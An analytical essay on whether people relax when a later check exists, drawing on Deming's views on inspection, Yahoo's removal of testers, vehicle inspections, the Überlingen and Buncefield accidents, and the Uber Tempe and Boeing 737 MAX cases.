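Deming also thought inspection was unreliable. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he complained that inspection results often cause strife because people do not trust the measurements. Even small differences between inspectors can make an estimated defect rate much less precise. In an example from *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), each inspector examines 51 items, and results from the same inspector have a correlation of 0.04. The variance of the estimated defect rate is then 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3 times what it would be if a different inspector examined each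 item. A factory could easily mistake the effect of a stricter inspector for worse work.

Deming's remaining objection was that several inspectors divide responsibility among themselves. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, gives this as one reason Deming considered inspection a poor filter for defects. The blogger apenwarr (2017), after reading about Deming, concluded that each inspector assumes another has checked the work and that nobody wants to make the others look bad. An inspector who wants to protect the others might find a defect and not report it.

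This last objection is about behaviour, but it concerns inspectors who rely on one another rather than production workers who rely on an inspector. The other two are mainly economic and could be right even if every worker took as much care as possible.

In 1975 Deming attributed about 85% of trouble to the system that managers had set up rather than to workers, and the Deming Institute quotes a later estimate of 94%. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes 20 workers whose defect rates all varied randomly around 2%. He concluded that they had given all they could and that only management could improve the result.

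That conclusion excludes the possibility that workers took less care because an inspector would check their work, but Deming's chart could not have ruled this out. If all the workers had relied on a final inspector and let their defect rates rise from 1% to 2%, the chart would have looked the same. In Deming's terms, the inspector would then have been a fault of the system.

*Out of the Crisis* describes one reason a worker might stop trying, in a passage Deming took from Lloyd Nelson. The worker's product will be defective however carefully she works, and she wonders why she should care if nobody else does. Deming's 1971 paper gives the example of a worker who receives defective parts from an earlier operation. This differs from upstream relaxation because bad earlier work discourages the worker, rather than a later check reassuring her. Removing the final inspector would not help her, and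 removing an inspection between the two operations could make her situation worse.

### When is inspection worth its cost?

Deming wanted to keep some inspection. For parts arriving from a supplier or an earlier operation, he proposed a rule that compares the share of defective parts, p, with the ratio k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ is the cost of letting one defective part through. If p is greater than k₁/k₂, the company should inspect every part. If p is smaller, it should inspect none, apart from enough checks to confirm that the supplier's defect rate is stable.

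SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one, so testing breaks even when 1% of circuits are defective. Only 0.015% are. Testing a circuit saves less than half a cent in repairs on average, so testing all 60 circuits in a television wastes about $17.70. In a department store, checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500. Checking breaks even when 0.05% of transactions contain a mistake, and 0.1% do, so the store should check them all.

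Inspecting a sample is often a poor compromise. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) considers a supplier that has delivered three defective parts in a million. A new batch of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. Inspecting 510 of them and finding no defects raises that chance only to 99.8%.

Baudin accepts the logic of Deming's rule but points out that the cost of a defect is hard to estimate, because much of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost of checking can also be hard to estimate, because it includes delay. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) offers its title as a rule of thumb for software companies.

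The rule also assumes the company will still test the finished product, so "no inspection" does not mean removing the last check. It treats p as fixed, as if workers would make the same number of mistakes with or without an inspector.

The rule can be extended to allow for relaxation and for an inspector who misses some errors. If u₀ is the upstream error rate without a reviewer, u₁ is the rate with one, and c is the catch rate, the reviewer is worth the cost if

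u₀ − (1 − c)u₁ > k₁/k₂

Suppose a second review costs the housing agency $6 per file and each wrong decision that goes out costs $300. Deming's rule favours review because the error rate, 4%, is higher than the ratio of these costs, 2%. If nobody relaxes, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents 2.4 wrong decisions per 100 files, which saves $720 for a cost of $600. If relaxation upstream raises the error rate to 5%, adding the reviewer reduces wrong decisions only from four to two per 100 files, and the agency just breaks even. Above 5%, the review costs more than it saves, though it still reduces wrong decisions until the upstream error rate reaches 10%.

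Deming made exceptions for work that nobody knew how to do without mistakes. According to Baudin, his examples were integrated circuits and a bank's calculations and paperwork, where he thought mistakes were "inevitable but intolerable". Curious Cat adds that he accepted full inspection in extreme situations, such as when safety is at risk. Benefit decisions are much like bank paperwork, so Deming might well have let the agency keep its second reviewer.

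### What replaces the final inspector?

Companies that followed Deming's advice mostly moved their checks or used them differently. Baudin says the major car companies reduced their dependence on inspection in the 1980s but still inspect to control and learn about their processes. Even the best manufacturers test every engine before it goes to assembly.

One replacement is *source inspection*, in which people check for the causes of defects where they work and correct them before making a bad part. A clamp that will not close on a part placed the wrong way round makes this check automatically. Baudin favours gauges and mistake-proofing devices built into production, because they check every part without causing delays or adding labour. The housing agency could similarly program its software to reject an application with no income figure.

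Some factories also let workers stop the production line when they notice a fault. This keeps faulty parts from piling up and lets people look for the cause while the evidence is fresh. A stoppage also makes the mistake immediately visible to the whole team and disrupts everyone's work.

Another approach is to return defects to the person who made them. Deming cautiously suggested that a company could pay workers to correct defects in the work they receive and charge the earlier worker who caused them. Like returning files to the first-line reviewer, this could make people more careful even if the final inspector stayed.

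But Deming also warned that drawing attention to individual defects can do harm. He thought that if a worker's defects vary only by chance, pointing to one of them is demoralising and costly. A conscientious worker who hears that 3% of last week's holes were off centre may make frantic adjustments and drill worse holes. Deming wanted workers to get quick feedback as a chart that shows when to change something and when to leave it alone.

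Factories that removed final inspection are difficult to learn from because they replaced it with other measures. If defects fell, workers may have become more careful because nobody would catch their mistakes, or the cause may have been better tools or a new penalty.

### What happened when Yahoo dropped its testers?

Between mid-2014 and early 2015, Yahoo stopped using a separate team to test its software. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (mjtsai, 2015) quotes an article by the journalist Tekla Perry, who interviewed two of the executives responsible, Amotz Maimon and Jay Rossiter. They said errors had fallen and development had become much faster.

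Engineers could no longer hand finished code to another team for checking. According to a forum discussion of the article, also titled *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, the code went live as it was, and a fault could shut down systems that customers were using. Rossiter said this caused "a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems". We would expect to hear this if the engineers had been relying on the testers.

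If fewer errors really reached customers after the testers left, and the testers had been good at catching errors, the engineers' work must have improved a lot. Suppose engineers used to make 100 errors a month and testers caught 60, so 40 reached customers. Without testers or a replacement, every error reaches customers, so the engineers would have to make fewer than 40 before customers saw any improvement. A fall in the number of errors reaching customers after a check is removed is therefore more informative than an unchanged number, which could mean only that the check had never caught much.

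However, the executives had another explanation, quoted in Perry's *No More QA*, which was that people who check things "add so much human error into the chain". If the testers had been introducing faults, or delaying fixes until they were harder to make, removing them could have reduced errors even if the engineers worked no more carefully than before.

Yahoo also changed much more than its testing team. The removal was part of a programme called Warp Drive, which replaced occasional large releases of code with continuous delivery, where engineers release changes as they finish them. Smaller changes are usually easier to test, and the cause of a failure is easier to find. *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two* (2016) reports that the executives wanted to force engineers to develop tools for checking their own code. Bennett, in *Developing without a Safety Net*, notes that automated checks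 took over work that people had done, and that code went live if it passed, so engineers' code still faced a later check.

The earlier system also left plenty of room for improvement. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker recalls that Yahoo had about 50 products and that each team released code in its own way, if it had a regular process at all. One team released about once a quarter. Yahoo also had a new chief executive in this period.

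Bennett accepts that reported errors fell but doubts that removing the testers was the reason. Reported errors are also a poor measure, because finding and reporting errors was the testers' job. Deming knew of a company that reduced its recorded defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors, but customers then began returning defective products and making claims. Yahoo's customers could complain too, but many people who run into a small fault on a website just try again or leave.

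The change in release schedule also complicates the comparison, because a company that releases code more often in smaller pieces can have fewer errors per release but more in total. Deming criticised a factory that counted each worker's defective items but not how many items the worker had made. A fair comparison at Yahoo would similarly need to measure errors relative to the amount of code the engineers changed, and count them the same way before and after.

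Accounts from other software companies also suggest that tools and skills matter. Google (2016) describes how specialist engineers built automated testing systems that made tests faster and more dependable, while manual testing shrank to checks on new features. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* describes a team whose testers had worked for months on a system for testing how parts of the software work together. After experienced developers joined them, the system was running within two weeks. The team gained from combining the two groups, mainly because the developers were good at building complex systems.

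The same account offers slight evidence that developers may take less care when a tester will check their work. The author, then a developer, admits to having repeatedly handed over code, got it back with a bug, fixed it and handed it over again. A developer with no tester might have checked the code more carefully before first handing it over. But difficult code can need several rounds of correction however careful the developer is, and the account does not compare working with and without a tester.

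The main objection to treating Yahoo as evidence that removing testers restored engineers' care is that new tools, smaller releases and more direct consequences could each have improved the code. Facing more direct consequences is also not quite the same as losing a reviewer, since Yahoo could have kept its testers and still made engineers responsible for repairing their own failures in the middle of the night.

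### Do car owners wait for the inspection?

Vehicle inspection laws may offer a cleaner test. Some US states require periodic car inspections, and a state that repeals this requirement does not normally give owners new tools for maintaining their cars. If owners had been neglecting maintenance because they expected an inspector to find any faults, they should take more care after the repeal.

Most studies have looked at accidents, not maintenance. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans placed compulsory inspection among measures with no effect on safety (f = −1) because many studies had looked for a benefit without showing one. He stressed that nobody can prove an effect is exactly zero. He also quoted the injury researcher William Haddon, who wrote in 1980 that no one had yet shown that inspection makes "any clear difference".

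Such a result has at least two possible explanations, and Marc Poitras and Daniel Sutter put both in the title of their 2002 paper on vehicle inspections, *Policy Ineffectiveness or Offsetting Behavior?* Inspections are ineffective if inspectors miss dangerous faults or if the faults they find cause few accidents. Suppose that mechanical faults cause 5% of accidents and inspections prevent a quarter of those. Even if owners maintained their cars as carefully as before, accidents would fall by only 1.25%, which ordinary differences between states could easily hide.

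Offsetting behaviour could come from either owners or drivers. An owner might leave a worn brake until the annual inspection. Failing often means paying for a repair the car needed anyway, so the owner loses little by waiting. Evans was more concerned with drivers. If an inspection forces someone to replace bald tyres, crashes caused by them may fall, but he thought other kinds of crash would probably increase, as seemed to happen with better brakes. That would be risk compensation after the inspection and would not mean that the owner had neglected the car beforehand.

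An example shows how many owners would have to put off repairs until the inspection before inspections became useless. Suppose 100 cars each develop a fault at a random time during the year. Eighty belong to careful owners who would normally take a month to repair it, and 20 belong to owners who would otherwise ignore it for two years. Without inspections, the cars spend a total of 560 months on the road with a fault. An annual inspection that finds every remaining fault would find it six months after it develops, on average. If the careful owners still make repairs within a month, the total falls to 200 months. If they all wait for the inspection, it rises to 600. Inspections stop reducing the total only when 72 of the 80 careful owners wait.

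Accident totals alone cannot show whether owners who would normally repair a fault promptly put it off when an inspection is due. Researchers would need to examine cars on the road in states with and without inspections, and find out whether their owners had delayed repairs for this reason. Finding more faults just before inspections would not be enough, since parts also wear out on cars whose owners weren't thinking about the inspection.

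## Do controllers, pilots and plant operators lean on last-line safety systems?

When two aircraft are on course to collide, machines usually make the last checks, only minutes or seconds before impact. International rules require air traffic controllers to work as if aircraft had no collision avoidance equipment, so regulators evidently saw a risk that people would rely on it. Official inquiries into the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen and the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot both found that staff did not know a last-line safety system was out of action. Only the Buncefield inquiry found that staff habitually relied on alarms.

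### Layers that keep aircraft apart

The Zurich control centre was responsible for both aircraft in the Überlingen collision. The official German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes the centre's layers of protection.

Each flight has a control strip, a slip of paper that lists its route, height and expected times. A planning controller uses the strips to spot flights that will pass too close where their routes cross, and warns the radar controller. The radar controller follows the aircraft on a screen and gives instructions to their pilots. At cruising height, aircraft normally had to stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

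The *short-term conflict alert* is software that uses radar data to predict where aircraft are heading, and it should draw controllers' attention to a problem they have missed. In Zurich it displayed a warning two minutes before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other with too little height between them. A loudspeaker gave a separate warning once they were that close.

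The *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS) is on board the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, calls this type of equipment ACAS. According to ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, it uses signals from other aircraft's transponders and does not depend on equipment on the ground. A *traffic advisory* first alerts the pilots to a possible threat. If the threat remains, a *resolution advisory* instructs them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves and should start within five seconds.

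The aircraft near Überlingen were approaching each other at about 700 knots, or roughly one nautical mile every five seconds. At that speed, the warnings should come at about these times:

| Warning | Who has to act | Time before collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert on screen | Controller | 2.5 minutes |
| TCAS traffic advisory | Pilots | 48 seconds |
| TCAS resolution advisory | Pilots | 35 seconds |
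| Conflict alert by loudspeaker | Controller | 33 seconds |

The loudspeaker adds little at such speeds, because TCAS has already given the pilots an instruction by the time it sounds.

### What changes when the later check is a machine?

When the later check is software, the people who respond to it can still slacken or defer to a trusted colleague, as some second inspectors did, even though the software cannot. A controller who has seen many false alarms may be slow to act on a real one, and a pilot may trust a controller's instruction more than an alarm.

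A machine can also stop working without anyone noticing, whereas staff at the housing agency can see when the second reviewer is away. A disabled alarm is as silent as a working one when nothing is wrong, so staff who had come to rely on the alarm would carry on as before.

Reliance also depends on the consequences for whoever made the mistake. According to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, the pilot and the controller should both file an incident report after a resolution advisory. In the effort model, this is like returning nearly every caught error to its author, which discourages relaxation. Controllers are probably more tempted to lean on the on-screen conflict alert, because it comes early enough for them to solve the problem with one instruction before the aircraft get too close.

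Reports discourage people from becoming less careful only if people file them. The BFU found that some Zurich controllers did not accept their company's internal reporting system because they suspected managers might use it to punish them.

### Rules against relying on collision avoidance

Under ICAO's rules on air traffic services (Annex 11), which BFU quotes, the presence of ACAS on aircraft "shall not be a factor in determining the need for air traffic services". A government may not, for example, leave an area without air traffic control because the aircraft there can warn their pilots of a collision. This rule guards against the kind of overcompensation that Sagan described.

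A second rule, in ICAO's Doc 4444, requires controllers to treat aircraft with and without ACAS identically. The way they separate aircraft "shall exclude consideration of aircraft capabilities dependent on ACAS equipment". This guards against risk compensation by controllers, who may not delay an instruction or accept a smaller gap because the pilots have TCAS.

Pilots may be tempted to use the TCAS display, which shows nearby aircraft, to keep their own distance from other traffic instead of leaving separation to the controller. Under the ICAO procedures in force in 2002, pilots were not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. After a resolution advisory, they had to return promptly to the controller's last instruction once the conflict was over. Another version of these rules, in *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, lists "enhancement of situational awareness" among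 the purposes for which pilots should use ACAS. Pilots may therefore use the display to understand the traffic around them, which could make it harder not to act on what they see.

Airlines are allowed to keep flying an aircraft for up to ten days after its collision avoidance system (TCAS) fails. This makes sense only if ordinary air traffic control is safe enough without TCAS.

These rules show that regulators anticipated reliance, but not how common it is or how well the rules prevent it. Frank Brenner, director general of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gave a similar warning in its magazine, HindSight (2015), also without measuring reliance. He advised that these systems need careful design and installation so that operators do not rely too much on automation.

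BFU comes closer to describing relaxation. It says that controllers should not work differently when the on-screen conflict alert is unavailable, but that a controller who knows it is unavailable may plan more cautiously. If so, the same controller plans less cautiously when the alert is on, which would be upstream relaxation. This is BFU's judgement, and it did not compare how controllers worked with and without the alert. Planned outages that controllers knew about would make that comparison possible.

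### Should safety calculations count the alerts?

The aviation industry calls conflict alerts and TCAS *safety nets*. In the early 2000s, EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission had a policy that risk assessments must show that air traffic systems meet their target level of safety without counting these nets.

Suppose the target allows one collision in 100 years, and ordinary control just meets it. If safety nets prevent 90% of those collisions, the actual rate is one in 1,000 years. Under the policy, planners cannot use up that margin. If they could count the nets toward the target, they could let ordinary control become ten times as risky, perhaps by giving each controller far more traffic, and still meet it. That would cancel the nets' whole benefit, even if every controller worked as carefully as before.

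Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, argued that the policy was wrong because safety nets are part of the system's defences, so a calculation that leaves them out does not describe the real risk. Brooker also thought the policy would tend to slow safety improvements, and wanted hazard analyses and safety audits to include the full effect of the nets in preventing deaths.

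The same invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose an organisation can afford only one of two projects. The first makes ordinary control 10% less risky, and the second increases the share of collisions that safety nets prevent from 90% to 95%. The first would reduce collisions by a tenth and the second would halve them, but only the first would improve the official figure. *Air traffic management innovation*, a summary of Brooker's work on this and related policies, warns that such rules were making it harder to introduce new technology in Europe.

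Brooker is right that leaving out the safety nets gives a misleading estimate of total risk. But leaving them out also prevents planners from using the nets to justify running ordinary control less safely. An organisation that included the nets in its estimate would need another way to prevent this, such as requiring ordinary control to meet a minimum standard without them.

Counting the safety nets also requires a realistic estimate of how often they work. For example, a wrong altitude from an aircraft's transponder can cause errors in both the conflict alert and TCAS, so the two do not always fail independently. EUROCONTROL later started a project to help define measurable performance requirements for the conflict alert and a consistent approach to safety nets on the ground and in the air.

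### Did reliance contribute to the Überlingen collision?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

Only one controller was working in Zurich, because a colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier. Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors and had switched the radar to a reduced mode, which removed the on-screen conflict alert. They had also turned off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system was faulty. The controller was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, and tried several times to phone the airport there but couldn't get through.

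The BFU calculated that the on-screen alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert was working, saw the danger a little over two minutes before it and tried 11 times to phone Zurich. The Zurich controller did not tell the Tupolev's crew to descend until 43 seconds before the collision, at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

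Seven seconds after the controller began that instruction, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev's crew and a command to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Boeing descended, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and descended too. The loudspeaker alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it.

The conflict alert could have made the controller relax only if the controller believed it was working and watched the aircraft less closely as a result. BFU's findings support the first condition. The controller did not know that the on-screen alert was off, although one passage of the report suggests that the controller had known and remembered only later. Nothing on the screen showed that the alert was missing. The written instructions for the work did not explain that it would be off, and neither controller had read them.

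The evidence that the controller relaxed because of the safety layers is much weaker. BFU attributes the late reaction mainly to the Airbus, the telephone fault and the lack of a second controller. A controller coping with all three could easily have missed the conflict even in a centre that had never had an alert. The investigators documented the missing layers but did not observe the controller relaxing because of them. At most, one can infer this from the controller's mistaken belief.

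BFU found that managers had known for years that one controller would work alone at night, and had tolerated it. The managers could also have relied on the alert, but BFU gives other reasons for the practice, including a staff shortage and more comfortable night shifts. The centre used to have three controllers on at night, and one would take a long break when traffic was light. The long breaks continued after the number fell to two. TCAS is unlikely to have started the practice, since Europe began to require it on large aircraft only in 2000.

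When the Swiss authorities questioned a similar daytime practice, the centre replied that it was common in other countries. That was a poor reason to think the practice safe, but the centre was not arguing that the alert would make up for a missing colleague.

The same controller had been working alone in May 2001 when two aircraft came too close together. BFU thought that this incident showed the value of the conflict alert. The company responded by talking with the controller for 30 minutes and adding a distance scale to its radar screens. It could have learned that one person was not enough. Concluding instead that the alert gave enough protection would be overcompensation, but BFU's account does not establish that the company did so.

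The Tupolev's crew trusted the controller over TCAS, their last-line safety system. Their operations manual described TCAS as an additional instrument and treated following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which BFU thought could be read as giving the controller priority.

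Telling people not to depend on a backup may lead them to give it too little weight when they need it. Controllers should ignore TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, while they are keeping aircraft apart, but pilots should obey it once it issues a resolution advisory. In October 2002 the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow such an advisory even when a controller tells them to do something else.

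Neither crew seems to have used the traffic display to keep its distance from the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew watched the Boeing on the display and discussed it, but started to descend only when the controller told them to. The Boeing's crew apparently noticed the Tupolev only when the traffic advisory sounded. Their procedures did not require them to watch the display constantly, so this was normal use of TCAS and not evidence that they had become careless.

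BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original height, so the Boeing would have passed above the Tupolev if it had stayed level. An added layer of protection can therefore contribute to an accident by conflicting with an earlier one, even if nobody has become less careful.

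### Did Buncefield's operators use a backstop as their normal signal?

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield, a large fuel depot north of London. The tank could hold six million litres, and a gauge showed its level on a screen in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the reading stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

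The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report on the causes, describes two separate kinds of protection on the tank, a gauge that could trigger three alarms as the level rose and an independent switch above them. Supervisors could set the first alarm, "user high", to tell them when to act. The "high" alarm came next, still below the tank's maximum working level, followed by the "high-high" alarm. The switch should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves automatically.

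The COMAH Competent Authority found that the eight supervisors relied on the gauge's alarms to control filling, each in their own way. During ordinary work, they sometimes let the fuel rise past the high alarm, less often to the high-high alarm, and occasionally beyond it. The claim that they used a backstop as their normal signal is only partly right, because the real backstop was the independent switch, and the report does not describe supervisors routinely waiting for it to stop the flow.

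Supervisors were using the user-high alarm as intended when they responded to it, but having little else to warn them was dangerous. All three alarms depended on the same gauge, so when the gauge stuck, none of them could sound. This was a common-mode error of the kind Sagan described.

The independent switch failed for a different reason. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the company that installed the switch, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They left it off, so the switch did not work. Nobody at the depot knew the switch needed the padlock.

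Reliance is better documented at Buncefield than at Überlingen, because the investigators established that supervisors at Buncefield relied on the alarms when filling tanks. But the investigators reconstructed this habit after the accident and did not compare how carefully people filled tanks with and without alarms, so it is an inference that the alarms made supervisors less careful.

Supervisors had other reasons to depend on alarms. The screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Supervisors could not directly see how fast fuel was arriving through two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of these two increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. If a tank had room for another 300 cubic metres, this increase would cut the time to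 overflow from 33 minutes to 20. Supervisors also worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week, and had little written guidance on how to fill the tanks.

Some of what the supervisors did suggests they felt worried rather than safe. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in just over three months. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. One supervisor asked for a backup to the independent switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

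The COMAH Competent Authority also found that the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. Dependence can grow just because one of two protections has failed, even if nobody feels safe enough to relax.

The depot also handled about four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, but much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002 and its work moved to the depot. The report does not say that managers accepted the extra fuel because they trusted the switch, so the increase is not clear evidence of overcompensation. In 2004 they kept Tank 912 in use for about three months when they knew that its previous switch was not working, and another busy petrol tank had operated without one for at least nine months. This suggests that they were willing to fill tanks with or without that last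 safeguard.

Those months could have provided better evidence that supervisors relied on the switch. If they had ended each fill at a lower level while they knew the switch was broken, then let the fuel rise higher after the depot replaced it, we could have concluded that a working switch probably made them less careful.

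## Do developers build weaker systems because a person will check?

At Buncefield, a machine was supposed to act last, after people had done their work, but in automated systems a person is usually supposed to correct the machine. Developers who leave a weakness in the machine may be dividing the work sensibly, overestimating how well the person will correct it, or making less effort because the person is there.

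Suppose the housing agency's software cannot read handwritten letters from landlords, so the developer sends those applications to a caseworker who has time to read them. This division of work is justified. Now suppose the software mishandles irregular incomes, and the developer believes that caseworkers catch 90% of the resulting mistakes when they catch only 10%. The developer has misjudged the caseworkers, but may still have worked as hard as possible on the software. Finally, suppose the developer would have spent two more weeks on irregular incomes if the software had issued decisions by itself, but skips the work because a caseworker will read everything. Only this third case is risk compensation, and it can happen even if the developer knows exactly how many mistakes caseworkers catch.

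A developer can relax because they overestimate what the reviewer can do, so one decision may involve both risk compensation and misjudgment. Accident investigators can usually establish whether the reviewer was able to do the job, and sometimes what the developer believed. They seldom have evidence of what the developer would have done without a reviewer.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, which was in control. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the system's design in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

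The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had designed the system to wait one second if preventing a collision required braking harder than a set limit, about 70% of the force of gravity. This delay, which Uber called *action suppression*, gave the system time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If braking within the limit could still prevent the crash after that second, the system would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake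 hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact.

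The operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

There is strong evidence that Uber expected too much of its operators. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse at it when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company also had a warning in its own records, which show that it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in the 11 months to February 2018, even though supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras facing the operators.

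It is harder to tell whether Uber also put less effort into the software because it had operators. The most suggestive evidence is that Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but had not designed the software to expect anyone to cross there. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

Uber fixed many of the weaknesses within nine months. In the company's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it had removed action suppression. It had also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on.

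However, a quick repair after a death does not show why the company had not made it earlier. Uber and Volvo said that their radars would have interfered with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Uber said it used action suppression because of false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can cause crashes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking. The new tests also took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a false alarm would probably do less harm.

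It is also unclear what Uber would have done without operators. The system was too unreliable to drive on public roads by itself, so Uber might have kept it off the road until it improved. If so, the operators allowed Uber to use a riskier machine without necessarily making the developers less careful, which would be closer to Sagan's overcompensation.

Uber had also weakened the human check. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one ready to drive and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which it said let it run more test vehicles. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed somebody who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road. Cutting the second operator reduced the later check rather than the work before it, so it was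 not upstream relaxation. But it left less help for the person the software still depended on to handle emergencies.

### Boeing's four seconds

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

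Boeing relied on pilots to handle any malfunction as they would a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which part of the tail keeps moving and forces the nose up or down. Pilots learn to stop this by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed they would recognise the failure within one second and react within three more.

This assumption affected how safe Boeing had to make the software. US certification uses four main hazard levels (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic), and higher levels bring stricter design requirements. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond in time. At that level, Boeing did not have to add a safeguard such as a second sensor. The Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight,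 also found that the rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

The crash rate can depend heavily on the pilots, even when the software and the sensor stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flights. If pilots recover from 999 of every 1,000 failures, there will be one crash in 100 million flights. If they recover from only 900 of every 1,000, there will be one in a million, or 100 times as many.

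Boeing tested how pilots responded, but the test was too easy. Its engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alarms at once might affect pilots.

Boeing also had evidence that four seconds might be too short. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test from 2012. One Boeing pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the danger of such a slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but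 the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two senior managers of the MAX programme said they had not known about the result either.

Real crews were slower still. The day before the first crash, a different crew on the same aircraft took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint. That crew landed safely, so a slow response was not always fatal, but theirs took far longer than Boeing had assumed.

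The mistaken estimate is therefore well documented. Boeing also came close to saying that its developers did less because the pilots would catch the error, which is better evidence of risk compensation than there is in the Uber case. In 2016 its engineers discussed whether a faulty sensor could make MCAS activate repeatedly. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the engineers had seen "no need to redesign MCAS" because the crew would be able to manage the problem.

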